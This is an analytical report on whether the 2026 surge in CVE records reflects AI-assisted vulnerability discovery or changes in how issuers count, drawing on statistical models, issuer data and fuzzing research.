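Monthly CVE counts vary too much for a Poisson model to be a reliable test for a break. December 2025 had 5,432 records, 1,449 above the average. That is 23 Poisson standard deviations, which under the model would be almost impossible by chance and so would indicate a historic break. But the count fell back to 4,275 in January, and November had been 15 standard deviations below the average.

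Much of this has a more ordinary explanation. Gooding (2025), in *November CVEs Fell 25% YoY, Driven by Slowdowns at Major CNAs*, traces the November dip to a few large issuers, including Patchstack, which had slowed down during an internal migration. If some of the missing records came out in December, the two months should be averaged, and their average of 4,221 CVEs is only 6% above the mean for the year.

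Batches of records inflate the variance in the same way. If an issuer releases records in equal batches of *m*, at random times, the variance of the total is *m* times its mean. The 2025 counts therefore vary about as much as if the whole CVE list came out in batches of 86. The daily data make batching on this scale more plausible. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) lists 619 records for 25 March 2026, of which Patchstack published 248, the Linux kernel 116 and Apple 87. An average day from January to April had about 169 records. Under a Poisson model, the daily standard deviation would be 13, but the scores that Gamblin gives for the most extreme days imply about 118. Jericho describes the Linux kernel team as often publishing nothing for days or weeks and then releasing a large batch. Issuers also publish mostly on weekdays, with 43% of records in those four months coming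 out on Tuesdays and Wednesdays and 8% at weekends.

The BIC doesn't prevent this, because it uses the same Poisson probabilities. The gap between December's count and the 2025 average alone adds about 470 points to the BIC, while the penalty for another break is 9.5. An analyst who followed the BIC strictly would keep adding breaks to fit variation in single months.

A negative binomial model is the usual remedy. It lets the underlying rate itself vary at random from month to month, so that

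variance = μ + α × μ²

When α is zero, this is the Poisson model. The 2025 data give an α of about 0.021, so the underlying rate typically varies by about 15%. December is then 2.5 standard deviations above the average. Any given month has about a 1% chance of being that high, and the chance of at least one such month in a year is about one in eight. The gap now adds only about 5 points to the BIC, so adding a break to explain it would no longer lower the BIC.

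The choice of model greatly affects when someone could have noticed the 2026 rise. Under the Poisson model, January 2026 is already 4.6 standard deviations above the 2025 average, though it had only 26 more records than January 2025. Under the negative binomial model, January is 0.5 standard deviations above the average, March 3.3, April 2.8, May 4.8 and June 6.5. A careful analyst using that model would have become suspicious in March and fairly sure in May. October is 22 standard deviations above the average, and there is no doubt under either model that the publication rate had changed.

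A year of data is not much for estimating α, and November and December contribute most of the variance. Without them, the standard deviation falls to 283, which is still four and a half times the Poisson figure.

### Linked months, unfinished months and chosen dates

The negative binomial model still treats each month as independent of the one before. But a scanning campaign or a new counting rule lasts for months, so one high month tends to follow another, which is called serial correlation. If neighbouring months have a correlation of ρ, then *n* months give about as much information about the average as *n* × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ) independent months. With a correlation of 0.5, two years of data give about as much information as eight independent months. An analyst who ignores this will be too confident about both the existence of a break and its date. The correlation can also be negative,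 when records delayed from one month are counted in the next, as may have happened in late 2025. Analysts can deal with both kinds of correlation by including the previous month's deviation in the model, or by estimating the uncertainty from whole blocks of consecutive months.

The latest month on a chart can be misleading because its count may be incomplete. On 21 November, Epoch AI had 12,087 records for November, 29% fewer than for October. Two weeks later, with the month complete, the count was 17,223. Scaling up the 21-day count in proportion is an easy correction and would have given 17,267. Counts for completed months hardly change; October's went from 17,004 to 17,001 between the two versions.

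Choosing the date of a break after looking at the data is a subtler error. If an analyst tests one month chosen in advance and accepts a false alarm rate of 5%, the test statistic must exceed 3.84. If the analyst instead tests every month except those near the two ends and reports the one with the largest statistic, the threshold for the same false alarm rate is about 8.7. Someone who sees a bend in a graph and then tests it can easily overlook that they picked that month from many.

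Taking the break date from outside the series, such as the date Mythos Preview was announced, avoids the problem only if there was one obvious candidate. In 2026 there were about a dozen releases and access programmes, and almost any month from February onwards is within a few weeks of one. A break that coincides with a release is therefore weak evidence that the release caused it.

Testing many issuers raises a similar problem. If each of 100 tests had a false alarm rate of 5%, about five issuers would seem to have accelerated by chance alone. Tests that assume a Poisson model would produce more false alarms than that, because many issuers publish in batches. The 24 issuers that Empirical Security found may therefore include some false alarms. Its data also ended early, so it probably missed some real accelerations.

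### Twenty-one organisations or all of them

The best-known chart of the 2026 rise, from Epoch AI (2026), counts only records rated high or critical from 21 notable organisations, rather than all CVEs, to leave out "noisy submissions from less reputable sources". The 21 organisations published about 1,550 such records in June and about 2,500 in July. Before the announcement of Mythos Preview, their highest monthly count was about 490, roughly a fifth of July's.

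The multiple is much smaller when all issuers are counted together. Epoch AI's full series has 5,421 high and critical records in July 2026, 1.9 times the 2,926 in March, the highest month before the announcement.

Empirical Security objects to this kind of analysis, without naming Epoch AI. It contrasts its own issuer-by-issuer method with others who "selectively picked a set of CNAs, aggregated them, declared AI a spike". The statistical point is sound. If 100 issuers of equal size vary at random by 15% and nothing else changes, the 21 that rose most will show an average increase of about 20%. Real issuers can vary far more than that, so picking those that rose most could produce a much larger spike.

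Whether the objection applies to Epoch AI depends on how it made its list. The list includes vendors whose software or hardware is widely deployed and major open-source projects or foundations, provided they have published at least 50 records since 2020. It has seventeen vendors, including Microsoft, Oracle and Cisco, and four open-source organisations (Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL). None of the criteria refers to recent growth, and most of these names would probably appear on any list of important software, though "widely deployed" and "major" leave room for judgement.

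The choice of organisations also matters because those with important software were the first to get the new models. At least four of the 21 (Apple, Google, Microsoft and IBM) had early access through Project Glasswing. High and critical records rose by about 2,500 across all issuers from March to July. The 21 organisations must account for at least four fifths of that increase, since they had published no more than about 490 such records in March. The fivefold rise is therefore real, and it took place largely in code that people depend on, but it doesn't represent the CVE list as a whole, where many issuers had no such access.

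Severity filters also make a series less stable, because issuers and other parties add or change scores after publication. Epoch AI raised the old record for its 21 organisations from about 440 to about 490 for this reason. With the earlier figure, July's count would have been 5.7 times the record. Counts for recent months may be revised in the same way.

### A forecast made before the rise

A forecast avoids the problem of chosen dates because it is made before the outcome is known. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit association, publishes a yearly forecast of the number of new CVE records. On 11 February 2026 it gave a median of 59,427 for the year and a 90% interval of 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). The top of this interval is nearly four times the bottom, so the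 forecast is easy to satisfy. Computer Weekly (2026) reported that FIRST also called totals of 70,000 to 100,000 "entirely possible".

In June FIRST raised its 2026 forecast to about 66,000 CVEs. Salivio (2026), in *FIRST raises 2026 vulnerability forecast to 66,000 CVEs*, reports that disclosures were running 46.3% above the earlier projection, alongside the February median of 59,427. These figures are inconsistent, because disclosures 46% above a path towards 59,427 would have put the year on course for about 87,000 rather than 66,000.

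The percentage comes from the calculation by Gamblin, a member of FIRST's forecasting team. It compares the 20,293 records published from January to April with an expected 13,873, which comes from monthly projections totalling 43,757 for the year, not from the median FIRST published in February. A third of that median is 19,809. The count at the end of April was therefore only about 2% ahead of an even pace towards the median, and the revision raised the median by 10%, so reports that the forecast had already failed badly by spring were mistaken.

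The break came afterwards. Gamblin's revised forecast of 65,632 total records used exponential smoothing, which extends a series from its recent values and gives the newest ones the most weight. It projected 5,326 records for May and 5,784 for October, but the actual counts were 6,824 and 17,001.

Gamblin had attributed the early overshoot almost entirely to two issuers cataloguing more flaws, some already known, and concluded, "This is not a vulnerability explosion." The model assumed that publication would continue under the same conditions, and Gamblin warned that the total could be lower if the cataloguing slowed. FIRST's own update gave AI a larger role. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises the update as attributing the overshoot to both AI-assisted discovery and wider cataloguing. Neither account led to a forecast near the outcome.

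By the end of November, Epoch AI had counted 106,057 records for 2026, 62% more than the revised forecast. The year's total would finish inside FIRST's original interval only if December added fewer than 11,617 records, a third less than November's count. Another month like November would bring the total to about 123,000.

A CVE count above such a wide interval would be good evidence that the process behind the records changed during 2026, and that evidence wouldn't depend on a breakpoint chosen with hindsight. But this is only one forecast for one year, and its failure wouldn't show whether more vulnerabilities were being found or a larger share of them were being catalogued.

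## Changes in who issues CVEs and what gets counted

In February 2024, the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, began issuing CVE identifiers. This raised the CVE total without anyone having to find more flaws. Kernel developers constantly fix bugs and backport many of the fixes, meaning they copy them into older versions that people still run. Few of these fixes used to get a CVE identifier. The kernel team reasoned that almost any kernel bug might be exploitable on somebody's machine, so it began giving an identifier to every backported fix that might matter for security. Epoch AI puts the number of these identifiers in the thousands and attributes the high CVE counts of 2024 and 2025 to this change.

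The total rose from 28,312 records in 2023 to 39,718 in 2024, a 40% increase, and May 2024 remained the highest month until December 2025. Other issuers also published more records, so the kernel caused only part of the rise. Anyone who tested the total for a break in mid-2024 would probably have found one and could easily have credited it to AI, since GPT-4 had been released a little over a year earlier.

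The CVE total had also jumped in 2017, from about 6,500 records to about 14,700. Until then, MITRE had assigned most identifiers itself, and by 2016 its backlog was so long that some researchers waited months or got no answer. It recruited more issuers and replaced email requests with a web form, so flaws that would have gone unrecorded began to get records. LLMs had no part in the increase, but fuzzing was spreading in the same years, so it is uncertain how much of the increase came from the administrative changes.

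### The issuers behind the 2026 rise

Between January and October 2026, issuers published about 50,000 more records than in the same months of 2025. Lbath and colleagues trace two thirds of the increase to six issuers: GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Google's Chrome team and Microsoft. The increases didn't all come at the same time. The table combines Gamblin's figures by issuer for the first four months with Epoch AI's total for 2025.

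| Issuer | Jan–Apr 2025 | Jan–Apr 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 785 | 4,313 | +3,528 |
| VulnCheck | 26 | 837 | +811 |
| VulDB | 1,419 | 2,210 | +791 |
| Linux kernel | 804 | 1,022 | +218 |
| Chrome | 52 | 252 | +200 |
| Mozilla | 73 | 176 | +103 |
| MITRE | 1,823 | 1,293 | −530 |
| Patchstack | 3,219 | 1,828 | −1,391 |
| All others | 7,740 | 8,362 | +622 |
| Total | 15,941 | 20,293 | +4,352 |

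Excluding GitHub and VulnCheck, the CVE count was 15,130 in early 2025 and 15,143 in early 2026. Growth at Chrome, Mozilla and elsewhere almost exactly offset the declines at MITRE and at Patchstack, which catalogues flaws in WordPress plugins.

This affects the date of the break. The best-fitting slope change in the total starts in January 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but GitHub and VulnCheck account for practically all the net growth up to the end of April. About nine tenths of the increase through October came after April. The apparent early start may therefore be specific to those two issuers rather than a general change in vulnerability discovery.

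Lbath and colleagues also divide the records by type of issuer. Records that vendors and projects issue for their own software rose 2.8-fold, after growing by at most 1.3-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug bounty companies, rose 1.6-fold. Together with the totals, these figures imply that vendors and projects produced about four fifths of the increase. Lbath and colleagues infer that LLM-based discovery has so far mainly helped vendors and projects search their own code.

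That may well be right, but they classify whole issuers rather than single records, using the CVE Program's issuer types. GitHub published records for 987 organisations in 2025, nearly all for code it doesn't own. If they count GitHub as a vendor or a hosting service, part of the 2.8-fold rise concerns other people's software.

### GitHub: old advisories or new reports

Any maintainer of a project on GitHub can request a CVE identifier from GitHub for free. *A year of open source vulnerability trends* reports that GitHub published 2,903 CVE records in 2025, with growth of 10 to 16% each quarter. In the first four months of 2026, GitHub published three times as many records as the roughly 1,400 expected from growth of 13% a quarter.

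Gamblin attributes this to a larger team and a campaign to give CVE identifiers to old advisories that had only GitHub's own identifiers. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) likewise describes part of the rise as housekeeping at GitHub and VulnCheck. If housekeeping is the main cause, many of the new records concern flaws people already knew about.

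GitHub's own explanation is that far more reports came in. According to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026), maintainers and others requested almost 4,000 identifiers in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. Private reports of suspected flaws went from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. Adding identifiers to old advisories wouldn't produce private reports, so by May, at least, the influx was real. It could still explain part of the growth in the first months of the year, because GitHub doesn't say how many of its records came from old advisories. (GitHub has also used the word "backfill" for its reviews of vulnerabilities older than its database. Those fell from 2,093 in 2024 to 367 in 2025, but they produce advisories, not CVE records.)

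GitHub granted 91 to 94% of CVE requests throughout the surge, a share similar to or slightly higher than in earlier years. A much looser rule would probably have raised this share. The share is weaker evidence of the quality of the original reports, because maintainers have usually accepted a report before they request an identifier.

The reports came from many people. Garrity (2026), in *The First CVE Wave*, puts the rise in GitHub's records at 476% by mid-May and quotes GitHub's Madison Ficorilli as saying that no reporter accounts for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) adds that reports quadrupled between the last 90 days of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, while the number of people reporting more than doubled. Reports per person therefore at most doubled, and the increase in reporters contributed at least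 as much to the growth. This roughly fits the spread of an existing tool, though a better model could also have drawn people in.

Limited staffing probably held down GitHub's count later in the spring. From mid-April, its reviewers regularly missed their own targets for publishing advisories, and a good share of reports waited several weeks. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that GitHub still issued more than 7,000 CVE identifiers during 2026, which Ficorilli believed to be a record for any issuer in a year.

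### The other five

VulnCheck and MITRE both assign CVE identifiers to vulnerabilities that no other issuer has claimed. MITRE's records fell by 530 while VulnCheck's rose by 811. If finders took their reports to VulnCheck instead of MITRE, up to two thirds of VulnCheck's early growth did not increase the total number of CVEs. Gamblin instead attributes MITRE's decline to the more than 400 issuers that now cover their own products.

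VulnCheck's CVE count is of little use as evidence about AI. Garrity, who works there, describes a flood of submissions that "started as slop" and later improved noticeably, but VulnCheck was a young issuer that was expanding anyway. Empirical Security found that VulnCheck's output had been accelerating ever since the company began publishing.

Chrome had the largest percentage increase among the software suppliers that Garrity highlights, at 563% by mid-May. VMware followed with 181%, Apache with 170%, Mozilla with 157%, HPE with 132% and F5 with 114%. Chrome's figure is partly due to its small base of 52 records in four months. Garrity picked out the notable increases and left out suppliers with few records, so these suppliers are not typical. Palo Alto Networks, which had been using several of the leading models for over a month, was up by only 37%.

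A change in how Google lists flaws may also have contributed. For years, Chrome's release notes grouped most of the flaws Google found internally in a single line without CVE identifiers, so Google could have raised its count just by listing them separately. It was already listing some separately before the surge. The early 2026 notes that FreeBSD reproduces list a flaw that Google found on 3 December 2025 under its own CVE identifier. A comparison with early 2025 may still mix the two practices.

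Counting security fixes avoids this problem, because a fix counts whether or not it has an identifier. Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 1,072 fixes in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 stable releases combined. That is an average of 536 per release, compared with fewer than 47 before. Chrome had come out every four weeks since 2021, so longer gaps between versions don't explain the increase. According to SecurityWeek, outsiders reported only 10 of about 90 high-severity flaws in Chrome 149 and about 40 of more than 300 lesser ones. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) reports 370 fixes in Chrome 151, still about eight times the old average. Most of Chrome's rise is therefore a real increase in what Google found and fixed, although the fixes don't show how much it spent on the search.

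Chrome will move from a four-week to a two-week release cycle in September 2026, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Plans Two-Week Release Schedule for Chrome*. A typical release will then contain about half as many fixes, even if Google finds flaws at the same rate, so comparisons between releases before and after the change will need care. Monthly counts should change much less, because Google has shipped weekly security updates since 2023.

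The Linux kernel's big rule change came in 2024 and therefore affects both years of the comparison. The kernel's records grew by only 27% in the first four months of 2026, so most of its contribution to the rise came later. According to Lbath and colleagues, kernel maintainers now ask people to treat any bug they find with an LLM as public, presumably because others with the same model will find it too. This newer rule could shorten the kernel's publication delay.

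The release calendar is the main thing to watch in Oracle's and Microsoft's counts. Oracle's quarterly schedule puts four releases in the first ten months of every year, so comparing January to October between years is fair, but comparing September with October is not. Microsoft fixed a record 570 flaws in its July 2026 round, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *We fixed More Chrome Bugs in June Than Over Past 2 Years*. Its monthly schedule can't explain the record, because each round covers about the same length of time. More searching is the likelier cause, since Microsoft had access to Mythos Preview and had built its own AI system for finding flaws.

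Some flaws that AI finds never reach the CVE list. Android Authority reports that Google's models check every change to Chrome's code within a day and stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May. Markovic (2026) notes in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* that cloud providers also often fix their own services without requesting an identifier. As more companies search their code before release, the CVE count could fall even as AI finds more flaws.

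### curl's new rule

On 26 October 2026, curl began sending most vulnerability reports to its public issue tracker. Daniel Stenberg, its lead developer, explains on daniel.haxx.se that anyone who finds a flaw of low or medium severity now has to report it openly on GitHub. Only high and critical flaws still go privately through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. The project made the change solely because a flood of reports has exhausted the maintainers. They hope outsiders will help assess the reports and check the fixes.

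In recent years, more than 90% of submissions to curl turned out to be below high severity, so the number of reports on HackerOne should drop by about that much even if people find just as many flaws. Maintainers will also close misdirected reports there as "informative" and ask reporters to resubmit them on GitHub, so the share of HackerOne reports that are confirmed will no longer be comparable with earlier figures.

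The dates of curl's CVE records should hardly change. Details become public as soon as somebody opens the issue, but curl still publishes the record on the day it releases the fix, perhaps weeks later. The number of records could rise or fall. The maintainers considered ignoring low-severity flaws, but another issuer would end up assigning the identifiers through the CVE Program's appeals process. Stenberg instead intends to reject more reports of flaws that hurt no actual users, which could reduce the number. Public reports may lead to more finds, because people already feed newly announced curl flaws to AI models to look for similar mistakes.

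### Why databases disagree

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 18% more vulnerabilities than Epoch AI did in January and 12% fewer in August. A broader definition of a vulnerability would normally raise the count in every month.

Markovic reports that attackers exploited 141 of the vulnerabilities disclosed by August, or about one in 431, which implies roughly 60,800 disclosures. Epoch AI's total for the same eight months is about 56,900. Google's count must therefore have been higher in most months before August.

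Different dating rules could produce this pattern, though this is only a guess. If Google assigns each flaw to the month it first became public, some flaws would appear earlier than in Epoch AI's series, and the latest month would lack those whose records had not yet come out. Epoch AI's series does fit another official figure. Greig cites CISA as counting more than 67,000 CVE records by late September, and Epoch AI's count would have passed that number around September 20.

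Epoch AI's figures for 2020 look incomplete. They show 621 records in January, 755 in February and 1,108 in March, then average about 1,300 a month for the rest of the year. No later year starts with a dip like this. This is probably because many flaws published in early 2020 had identifiers beginning with CVE-2019 and the data set leaves these out. If the true level matched the rest of the year, the first three months are short by about 1,450 records. Gamblin has the same total of 14,287 for 2020, but this is not independent confirmation because both draw on the same repository. Starting the baseline in 2021 avoids most of the problem.

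In 2021, 58% of the records in Epoch AI's series had no usable severity score, compared with 5% in October 2026. The number of high and critical records would therefore have grown considerably even if the flaws themselves had not changed. Epoch AI uses the issuer's score when there is one and a third party's otherwise, so scores added late can also change past counts, as they did for its 21 organisations. Some issuers, including curl, never provide a score.

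The National Vulnerability Database used to fill many such gaps, but now does so only for selected flaws. Greig reports that submissions to it rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were a third higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. In Epoch AI's series, published records rose by 23% in that quarter. The database's backlog doesn't delay publication on the CVE list, but it can distort any series that uses the database's severity scores or weakness-type labels.

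Issuers can also process only so many findings. At a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026), Ben Edwards of Empirical Security pointed out that people must still review findings before they become CVE records. Participants also reported that overloaded suppliers were struggling to confirm flaws in time. The near-halt in growth in November could therefore mean that reviewers had reached capacity, and a later rise could mean only that issuers had hired more reviewers.

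### A procedure for separating rules from discoveries

An analyst can remove much of the administrative noise by testing each issuer separately. The method has five steps.

1. Choose the issuers before looking at the period in question, and include only those with at least two years of earlier records. Count new issuers separately. If a vendor takes over its own products from MITRE, add the vendor's records to MITRE's for those products, so that the transfer doesn't look like growth. A fixed list of names is not enough: Linux is one of Epoch AI's 21 organisations, but issued nothing before February 2024.
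2. Record the date of every change in rules, release schedule or staffing, as in the table below.
3. Test each issuer for a break, using a model that allows for batches and for the number of tests. Let the level shift on the date of each known rule change, and see whether a break remains.
4. Compare the records with a number that the rule doesn't affect, such as Chrome's security fixes or the private reports on GitHub. For Mozilla, which puts several bugs under one CVE record, the individual bugs are the better measure.
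5. Add up the issuers again and state how many accelerated, as well as how much the largest contributed.

| Date | Change | Likely effect on the counts |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Linux kernel team becomes an issuer | Lasting rise in records with no change in finds |
| Late 2025 to spring 2026 | GitHub gives CVE identifiers to old advisories | Temporary rise, mostly in flaws already known |
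| September 2026 | Chrome halves its release cycle | About half as many fixes per release, little change per month |
| 26 October 2026 | curl moves low and medium reports to GitHub | Sharp drop on HackerOne, uncertain effect on CVE records |
| February 2027 and January 2028 | Google's Project Zero shortens its disclosure deadline | Short bursts of earlier publication |

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, will cut its disclosure deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The team sent vendors only 376 reports between 2019 and 2021, about ten a month, so the change will matter for the CVE total only if other finders adopt the same deadlines.

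A cruder version of the procedure, which removes the six largest contributors entirely, already works on the 2026 data. It excludes even Chrome, whose increase was mostly real. The remaining issuers still published about 16,700 more records from January to October than a year earlier. That increase equals 42% of the 2025 total for all issuers, including the six. The full count had grown by only 20% from 2024 to 2025. Changes at GitHub and VulnCheck can therefore explain much of the early rise, but not the size of the increase by October.

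## What fuzzing and earlier code audits did to the counts

Fuzzing is the closest precedent for AI as a new way of finding vulnerabilities. It also spread within a few years, ran with little human attention and found thousands of flaws in code that experts had already read. Studies of what it found and when give some idea of how vulnerability counts change after a powerful new search method arrives.

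### How fuzzing works and how it spread

The first fuzzers, from 1990 onwards, fed programs random input. Modern ones are coverage-guided, meaning they track which parts of the code each input reaches. Ding and Le Goues (2021), in *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs*, describe the procedure as a loop. The fuzzer picks an input from a pool, alters it slightly and runs the program on it. If the program crashes, the fuzzer reports the input. If the program executes code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the new input to the pool so that later alterations can build on it. Over millions of repetitions, the inputs reach deeper into the program.

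Before running a fuzzer, people have to write a fuzz target, a small function that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test. A fuzzer can't find a flaw in code that no fuzz target reaches, however long it runs. People usually also build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that forces a crash when the program misuses memory in a way that would otherwise go unnoticed.

Michał Zalewski released AFL in 2013. It works directly on ordinary command-line programs and became one of the most popular coverage-guided fuzzers. In 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, which fuzzes open-source projects on Google's machines, usually every day, and files a private report for each new bug. More than 1,000 projects have joined. OSS-Fuzz has reported over 400 bugs in FFmpeg alone, according to *Fixing Security Vulnerabilities with AI in OSS-Fuzz* (2024). In 2017 Google started syzbot, which does the same for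 the Linux kernel.

Very few of the bugs OSS-Fuzz found reached the CVE list. Ding and Le Goues collected 23,907 OSS-Fuzz reports from 316 projects, dated May 2016 to October 2020, and searched the CVE records for links to them. They found 98, or 0.4%. Many of the bugs were harmless or could only crash a program, but thousands were severe. The search would have missed CVE records without a link, so the true share may be somewhat higher. Even so, OSS-Fuzz can hardly have caused much of the 2017 jump in the CVE total.

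A new tool can therefore find a huge number of flaws without changing the CVE count much. If people now request CVE records more readily for flaws found by AI than they did for flaws found by fuzzing, CVE counts overstate how many flaws AI has found relative to fuzzing.

### The burst after a project joins OSS-Fuzz

*Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) examines about 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, each with at least a year of data. For each session number, it calculates the share of projects in which fuzzing found a bug. That share was 36% in the first session and 20% in the second. It had dropped below 5% by the 26th, then stayed around 2.19%, drifting slightly downward over more than 2,000 sessions.

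Since nearly all projects have one session a day, the burst was mostly over within a month. After that, the rate was about eight sessions with a find per project per year. These figures count projects with a find, not bugs. A first session that found fifty bugs counts the same as one that found a single bug, so the burst in bugs was probably larger.

Much of the remaining rate comes from new code. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier study in which recent changes had introduced 77% of the bugs that fuzzing found. This roughly matches the invented project, where a better tool brought only a temporary burst of discoveries.

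Ding and Le Goues plotted the running total of bugs for each project with more than 200 bugs, and many of these projects had several bursts separated by long stretches with few finds. They didn't measure how quickly an initial burst fades. Google's scheduling makes the bursts steeper because it gives more computing time to fuzz targets that are currently reaching new code. These results are compatible with the other study's average over 878 projects, because later bursts come at different times in different projects and disappear when averaged.

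A burst of finds in one project is weak evidence of a better tool, because fuzzing produces such bursts on its own. Bursts in many projects at once are harder to explain this way. The 2026 rise in CVE records has also lasted most of a year, much longer than the typical OSS-Fuzz burst. But if projects started using a new tool at different times, the total would rise for longer than a burst in any one project.

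### Old bugs in the Linux kernel

*SyzRetrospector* (Bursey, Amiri Sani and Qian, 2024) reports that syzbot found more than 5,570 bugs in the Linux kernel in about six years, or 2.58 a day, and that developers had patched 4,604 of them. Fixes often lagged behind. In 2019, Ruohonen and Rindell counted over 800 unresolved crash reports for Linux and three other kernels (*Empirical Notes on the Interaction Between Continuous Kernel Fuzzing and Development*).

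On average, syzbot took 405 days to find a bug. To learn why, Bursey and colleagues rebuilt old versions of the kernel and the fuzzer for 559 bugs and looked for the earliest date on which syzbot could have found each one. For the first 331 days, on average, syzbot could not have found the bug, for instance because the fuzzer did not yet have a description of the relevant part of the kernel. Finding it then took another 74 days. More computing power shortens only the second delay. In a small test, doubling the number of virtual machines from 10 to 20 halved that delay.

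The range of bugs that syzbot could find grew in jumps. In September 2020, one update let it test 20 more file systems and exposed many bugs, some of them years old. New sanitizers had a similar effect. Bursey and colleagues looked at eight bugs that a sanitizer for uninitialised memory had found around the time it was introduced, and concluded that adding the sanitizer had directly revealed four of them. Later improvements to existing sanitizers exposed few bugs.

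Their data also show how long the supply of old bugs lasted:

| Year found | Bugs in the sample | Dating from before 2017 | Dating from the same year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 105 | 40 (38%) | 57 (54%) |
| 2019 | 116 | 37 (32%) | 53 (46%) |
| 2020 | 165 | 42 (25%) | 63 (38%) |
| 2021 | 86 | 23 (27%) | 31 (36%) |
| 2022 | 70 | 10 (14%) | 40 (57%) |

By 2022 syzbot was running out of old bugs it could find, although Bursey and colleagues say that its total finds had not dropped. They doubt that the kernel had only a few old bugs left. Syzbot still didn't cover all of the code, and work on extending its coverage had slowed since 2020. The sample also leaves out bugs that took more than half an hour to reproduce, which may well include some of the oldest.

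Old bugs kept turning up in the kernel for five years, whereas the typical OSS-Fuzz burst lasted weeks. This is probably partly because developers kept extending syzbot to test more code. AI models might prolong a burst in the same way if each new release finds flaws the previous one could not.

### The exponential cost of more fuzzing

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, found that adding machines works badly when a fuzzer stops finding flaws. With twice as many machines, a fuzzer finds the same flaws in half the time, but the number of machines it needs to find more flaws in the same time grows exponentially with the number of extra flaws.

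The reason is that some flaws are far rarer than others. If *p*_i is the chance that a random input triggers flaw *i*, the expected number of different flaws found after *n* inputs is

*S*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *p*_i)^*n*]

If one input in a million triggers a flaw, a fuzzer will almost certainly miss it in the first ten thousand inputs and almost certainly find it within ten million. The fuzzer therefore finds flaws roughly in order from the easiest to trigger to the hardest. If each flaw is half as likely to turn up as the one before, doubling the number of inputs adds only one flaw.

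Böhme and Falk tested this with two popular fuzzers, AFL and libFuzzer, on almost three hundred programs, using more than four years of processor time. In most cases, each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of extra finds. They simulated thousands of machines by treating a long run on one machine as a short run on many, which assumes that the machines share their discoveries instantly and without overhead.

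In a hypothetical example, fuzzers have searched a stable program at a constant rate for eight years, and each doubling of the total search finds five more flaws. Finding the next five takes as much fuzzing as the previous eight years combined. Finding those five within a month would take 96 times the usual number of machines, and finding fifty in a month would take about 98,000 times the usual number.

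*UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that well-coordinated machines can speed up fuzzing more than in proportion to their number, and suggests that this might threaten Böhme and Falk's law. The speedup would probably only weaken the law. Even if every doubling of the machines tripled the amount of searching, finding fifty flaws in a month would still take about 1,400 times the usual number of machines.

A large, sudden rise in flaws found in well-fuzzed code is therefore hard to produce with more fuzzing alone, which strengthens the case for looking at heavily audited projects. In the earlier comparison between a better model and a bigger budget, every flaw within a tool's reach was equally easy to find, so five times the effort found five times as many flaws. Böhme and Falk point out that their law does not hold in that case. When some flaws are much harder to find than others, a bigger budget produces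 a much smaller rise.

The law applies only to fuzzers that choose inputs at random, and only while their design stays the same. Several practitioners told Böhme and Falk that better fuzzers were the way forward, and one thought that better ways of altering inputs could reduce the resources needed by orders of magnitude. A language model that reads code departs further from random fuzzing. Random alterations will almost never trigger the sixteen-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, but somebody reading the code can notice that the number 65,535 has two meanings. Mythos Preview found a similar flaw in Firefox that fuzzers had missed for years, in which a table with more than 65,535 rows overflows a 16-bit field.

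A similar law of diminishing returns could apply to AI searches, at least among the flaws a model can find, because repeated runs of one model differ partly at random and some flaws are surely harder for it than others. But when a new method is first used on well-fuzzed code, it may find many flaws with little effort. A sudden rise in the number of flaws found there could come from a recent jump in ability, or from the first large budget for models that had been good enough for some time.

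### Whether searching uses up the flaws

People disagreed about depletion long before AI could find vulnerabilities. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, used public vulnerability data from around 2002 to ask whether all the work of finding flaws made software noticeably safer. He treated each release of a program as having a fixed stock of *N* flaws. If each remaining flaw is equally likely to be the next one found, and fixes add no new flaws, the rate of finds should fall exponentially:

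rate = *N* × *b* × e^(−*bt*)

Here *t* is the time since release and *b* is the rate at which searchers find each flaw. Rescorla could not rule out that the overall rate of discovery stayed constant for long periods. Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1 and FreeBSD 4.0 showed no convincing decline. Red Hat 6.2 did, but other factors may have caused it. These results don't rule out depletion, because the data were rough and omitted every flaw still undiscovered when the study ended.

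In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter studied OpenBSD, whose developers had always prioritized security. They merged the project's own vulnerability list with four public databases, covering May 1998 to November 2005, and searched old source code to find when each flaw first appeared. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were foundational, meaning they were already in the first version studied. Developers repaired 39 of these during the first five release periods (about two and a half years), 33 during the next five and 15 during the last five. Statistical tests supported a decline, but it was slow, with half of the foundational flaws surviving for at least 2.6 years.

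The study did not measure effort either, so people may have spent less time on the old code. Ozment and Schechter also counted some groups of related flaws as one, which they admit may exaggerate the decline. An extensive audit before the study began does not show up in the counts, because the developers fixed many vulnerabilities without reporting them.

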